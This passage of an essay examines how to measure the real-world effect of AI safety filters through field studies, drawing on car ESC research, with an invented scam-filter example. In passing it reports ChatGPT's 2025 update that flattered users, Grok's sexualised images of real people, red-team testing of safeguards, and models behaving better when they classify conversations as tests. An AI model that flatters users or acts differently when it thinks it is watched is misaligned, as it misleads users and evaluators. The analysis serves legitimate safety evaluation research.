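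The outcome should matter in itself, so money lost to scams is a better measure than the number of blocked requests. The filter also must not affect how anyone counts the outcome. Police recorded crashes the same way whether or not a car had ESC, but an AI company may count misuse with the same tools it uses to stop misuse. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases in the first half of 2026, 2,018 of them from a classifier that detects previously unknown material. A better classifier would raise that second number even if abuse had fallen. For the scam filter, banks could collect reported messages and the company could match them to its logs, if it kept the same logs for both groups.

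### Comparison groups and the amount of use

The best comparison group is one the company chooses at random. If it can't, it can introduce the filter in some places before others. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to compare how petitions changed in each country, following a plan registered in advance. The tool changed the text of petitions but not their outcomes, so a study that measured only the text would have given a misleading idea of its benefits. But because only one country got the tool late, any event that affected only Australia could distort the result.

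Researchers also need an outcome that the method should not change, like the control crashes in the ESC studies. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used posts in unrelated pornographic categories for this purpose. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and a large deepfake site shut down within a week. The paper used the unrelated posts on three other sites to estimate how many deepfake posts those sites would have had without these events. The actual numbers were at or above the estimates on all three. On one site the increase began before either event, so something else was probably contributing there.

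AI companies can measure use directly by counting messages, an advantage ESC researchers rarely had. Outsiders usually lack those counts, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes estimating trends in harm and in use separately. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds corrections for late reports and for public attention, which it measures with Google search data.

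The study would also need to check that the method was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting turned off Anthropic's filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The setting also turned off the record of flagged messages. A study that counted those contractors as protected would have underestimated the filters' effect.

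A tool that works may still go partly unused. In a field experiment at Alibaba, some customer service workers got access to an AI assistant but didn't always follow its suggestions, so *Generative AI in Action* (2026) estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use. If the scam filter stops 60% of scams in the messages it checks, but half of a customer's messages bypass it, giving that customer the filter would prevent only about 30% of the scams sent to them.

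Separate teams should then study the question using different methods. One could compare scams with an unrelated harm, as Dang did with control crashes, and another could calculate scams per million messages, as Farmer calculated crashes per registered car. The teams should also use different data where they can, which Dang and Farmer did not do.

### A worked example

Suppose the company switches the filter on for some customers, and researchers count confirmed scams over the next year. As the control outcome they use copyright complaints, which a scam filter should not affect. (All the numbers are invented.)

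| | Customers without the filter | Customers with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed scams | 300 | 120 |
| Copyright complaints | 10,000 | 12,000 |

The customers with the filter had 20% more copyright complaints, which suggests that they used the model about 20% more. Without the filter, we would expect them to have had 360 scams, but they had 120. The odds ratio is

(120/300) / (12,000/10,000) = 0.33

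which is a 67% reduction. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/300 + 1/120 + 1/10,000 + 1/12,000), or about 0.109, which gives 95% bounds of about 59% and 73%.

Those bounds are based on treating each scam as independent, which is more reasonable for crashes than for scams. If each scammer ran ten scams, the 420 scams would come from only 42 people, and the bounds would widen to about 35% and 83%.

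The table shows how the answer changes when the other assumptions fail. The researchers would measure a 67% reduction in every case.

| What is really happening | Scams expected without the filter | True reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 360 | 67% |
| The filter also prevents 20% of copyright complaints | 450 | 73% |
| The filter somehow raises copyright complaints by 20% | 300 | 60% |
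| Customers with the filter would have had half as many scams per complaint anyway | 180 | 33% |
| Customers with the filter would have had a third as many scams per complaint anyway | 120 | 0% |

An imperfect control outcome changes the result only a little, but if more careful customers are the ones who adopt the method, their care could explain the whole result. This risk is greater than in the ESC studies that compared successive buyers of the same car model. For example, a bank that switches on every available filter may have far less than a third of the scams of an anonymous app developer who switches on none.

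Selection can also hide a real benefit. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its blocking filters. If the company chose users it trusted, they probably caused less harm than other users, and a simple comparison of the two groups could make the filters look useless.

Random assignment would remove this problem, and the study would not have to be very large. With two equal groups and plenty of control reports, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in scams, from an expected 350 without the filter to 280 with it.

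### Methods that arrive with new models

AI companies often introduce a safety method and a new model together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Companies also rarely test a model both before and after adding its safeguards, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025).

But a filter is a separate piece of software, and companies do change it without changing the model. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter that passes risky biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter passed on about 85% fewer biology questions in testing. That figure measures convenience rather than harm, but the company could have given the new filter to a random half of its customers first and compared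 the two groups.

OpenAI also has a method it can switch on and off, which lets ChatGPT keep short notes about signs of serious risk in earlier conversations and use them in later ones. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in difficult test cases about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also compared everyday chats with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. That comparison is a useful check for side effects, but OpenAI reported no results from real use.

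Training is harder to study because it changes the model itself. A company could still run two versions side by side, or learn from reversing a change. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more likely to flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. If some harm rose and fell with the update, few other causes would fit the timing, but three days is too short to detect most harms.

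The speed of new releases is a further difficulty. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about why randomised trials are hard to run on advanced AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* gives one reason, that rigorous long studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and suggests running a new trial every six months.

A trial of a filter could continue through new model releases. If both groups get each new model on the same day and only one group has the filter, the difference between the groups still measures the filter's effect, averaged over several models.

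### Rollouts that reach everyone at once

A field study of an AI safety method would need a comparison group without the method. Cars with and without ESC shared the road for decades because carmakers couldn't add it to every car at once. Software companies can update every user overnight, which leaves no comparison group, but AI companies can choose to go more slowly, and sometimes do. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI gave a long-running model to a limited group of its own staff and found failures that its earlier tests had missed. To measure the effect of the new safeguards, OpenAI would also have needed a group without them.

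A company may reasonably object that withholding a safeguard is unethical, and for a filter against biological weapons this objection is decisive. For less severe harms, the company could randomize the order in which customers get the filter, so that everyone has it within a few months. Getting a filter first is not always an advantage. Anthropic's original biology filter for Fable 5, for example, blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about lab results and symptoms.

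Researchers can also randomise within a single task, as Sawarni, Xing and colleagues did in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). Each time an AI agent was about to use a tool, such as one that changes a customer's order, their software decided at random, with even odds, whether a reviewer would check the action first. This shows which actions are worth checking. In a simulated online shop, reviews made the agent more likely to complete several kinds of order-handling task, while in another test the effect varied between agents and skills. Researchers can't just add the effects of individual reviews together, because one review changes what the agent does next, so a company that wants to review every cancellation has to estimate the effect of that whole policy. Sawarni and colleagues have so far used the method only on benchmarks, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a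 business could try it on its own agents.

Some rollouts leave a comparison group by accident, but it may be a poor one. Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X between 31 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, many of them sexualised pictures of real people. It had posted 311,762 in the nine days before the surge, according to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that X then limited image generation to paying users, while the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone.

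Comparing misuse on X with misuse on the app could exaggerate the benefit of the limit. If people who lost access on X moved to the app, misuse would fall on X and rise on the app. Euronews (2026) reported that people could get around X's later restrictions by using Grok's own website.

### Private data

Companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and much of it is personal. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each team analysed about 250,000 conversations through a tool that showed them only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models, but it could not block a finding because it was inconvenient (Anthropic, 2026).

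None of the three teams studied a safety method, but a similar arrangement could work for one if the tool showed results separately for customers with and without the filter. Claude sorts the conversations by answering the researchers' questions about them, so a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. This is a serious weakness because nobody can read the conversations to catch the error. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

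Outsiders can do some of the work with public data. When OpenAI repeated its forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to detect a tenfold change in bad behaviour, but probably not a 30% change.

Governments could collect data on harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for developers and users to report harmful incidents, like those in other industries. To help researchers judge safety methods, each incident report would have to state which model and safeguards were in use, just as Dang used vehicle identification numbers to work out which cars had ESC.

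### Harms too rare to count

If a harm has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*). This equals 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

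We can learn little from a count of zero, as the case of Anthropic's contractors shows. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with models whose biological filters were off. Anthropic later had Claude search these exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

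One person's exchanges are not independent, so it makes more sense to count people than exchanges. Dividing 3 by 133 million exchanges gives an upper limit of one case in 44 million, while dividing 3 by 50,000 people gives one person in about 17,000. Among 100 million customers, that second rate would mean 6,000 people trying to misuse the model. Contractors may also behave better than anonymous customers, since they work for an employer. Because the search found no misuse without the filters, even perfect filters could not have produced a measurable reduction in this group.

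The rate of catastrophes is even harder to measure. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to one a year, and nobody would run the experiment for longer to get a better estimate. OpenAI's forecasting method has a similar limit, since the company does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

When a harm is rare, the best approach is to measure something more common that comes before it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to do this. The developer estimates the risk without its AI assistant, then with an unprotected assistant. Next, the developer has testers try to get past the safeguards, measures how long that takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers would give up sooner. That last estimate depends heavily on how patient real attackers are, which tests with hired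 testers can't show. A field study could help by recording how many attempts ordinary scammers make before they stop, though a terrorist may be more persistent.

### People and models that adapt

Unlike a skid, people who misuse AI can respond to a safety method by moving to another company's model. If the scammers in the example carried out half of the 240 prevented scams elsewhere, the total reduction would be 33% instead of 67%. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret their results as people moving between sites in this way, so a study should count harm across several companies where it can. Models may also behave better when they classify a conversation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the conversations in traditional test sets as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. Field studies use real conversations, so they largely avoid this problem.

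### Whether to wait for field evidence

Some researchers think demanding this kind of evidence is a mistake when the possible harm is catastrophic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did. An article in Lawfare supporting SB 1047, a proposed California law on catastrophic AI risk, argues that waiting could delay restrictions until it is too late. One of GovAI's lessons is to develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them.

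They are right that a cheap filter with a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth using without field evidence that it has prevented one, since that evidence may never exist. But using a method early doesn't make it more likely to work, and without field studies people might still believe that ABS greatly reduced deaths.

Casper and colleagues want regulators to begin by making AI risks easier to identify and study. A company can act quickly on one risk while studying another by giving every customer its biological filter immediately, based on tests, and introducing its scam filter to customers in random order and publishing the results.
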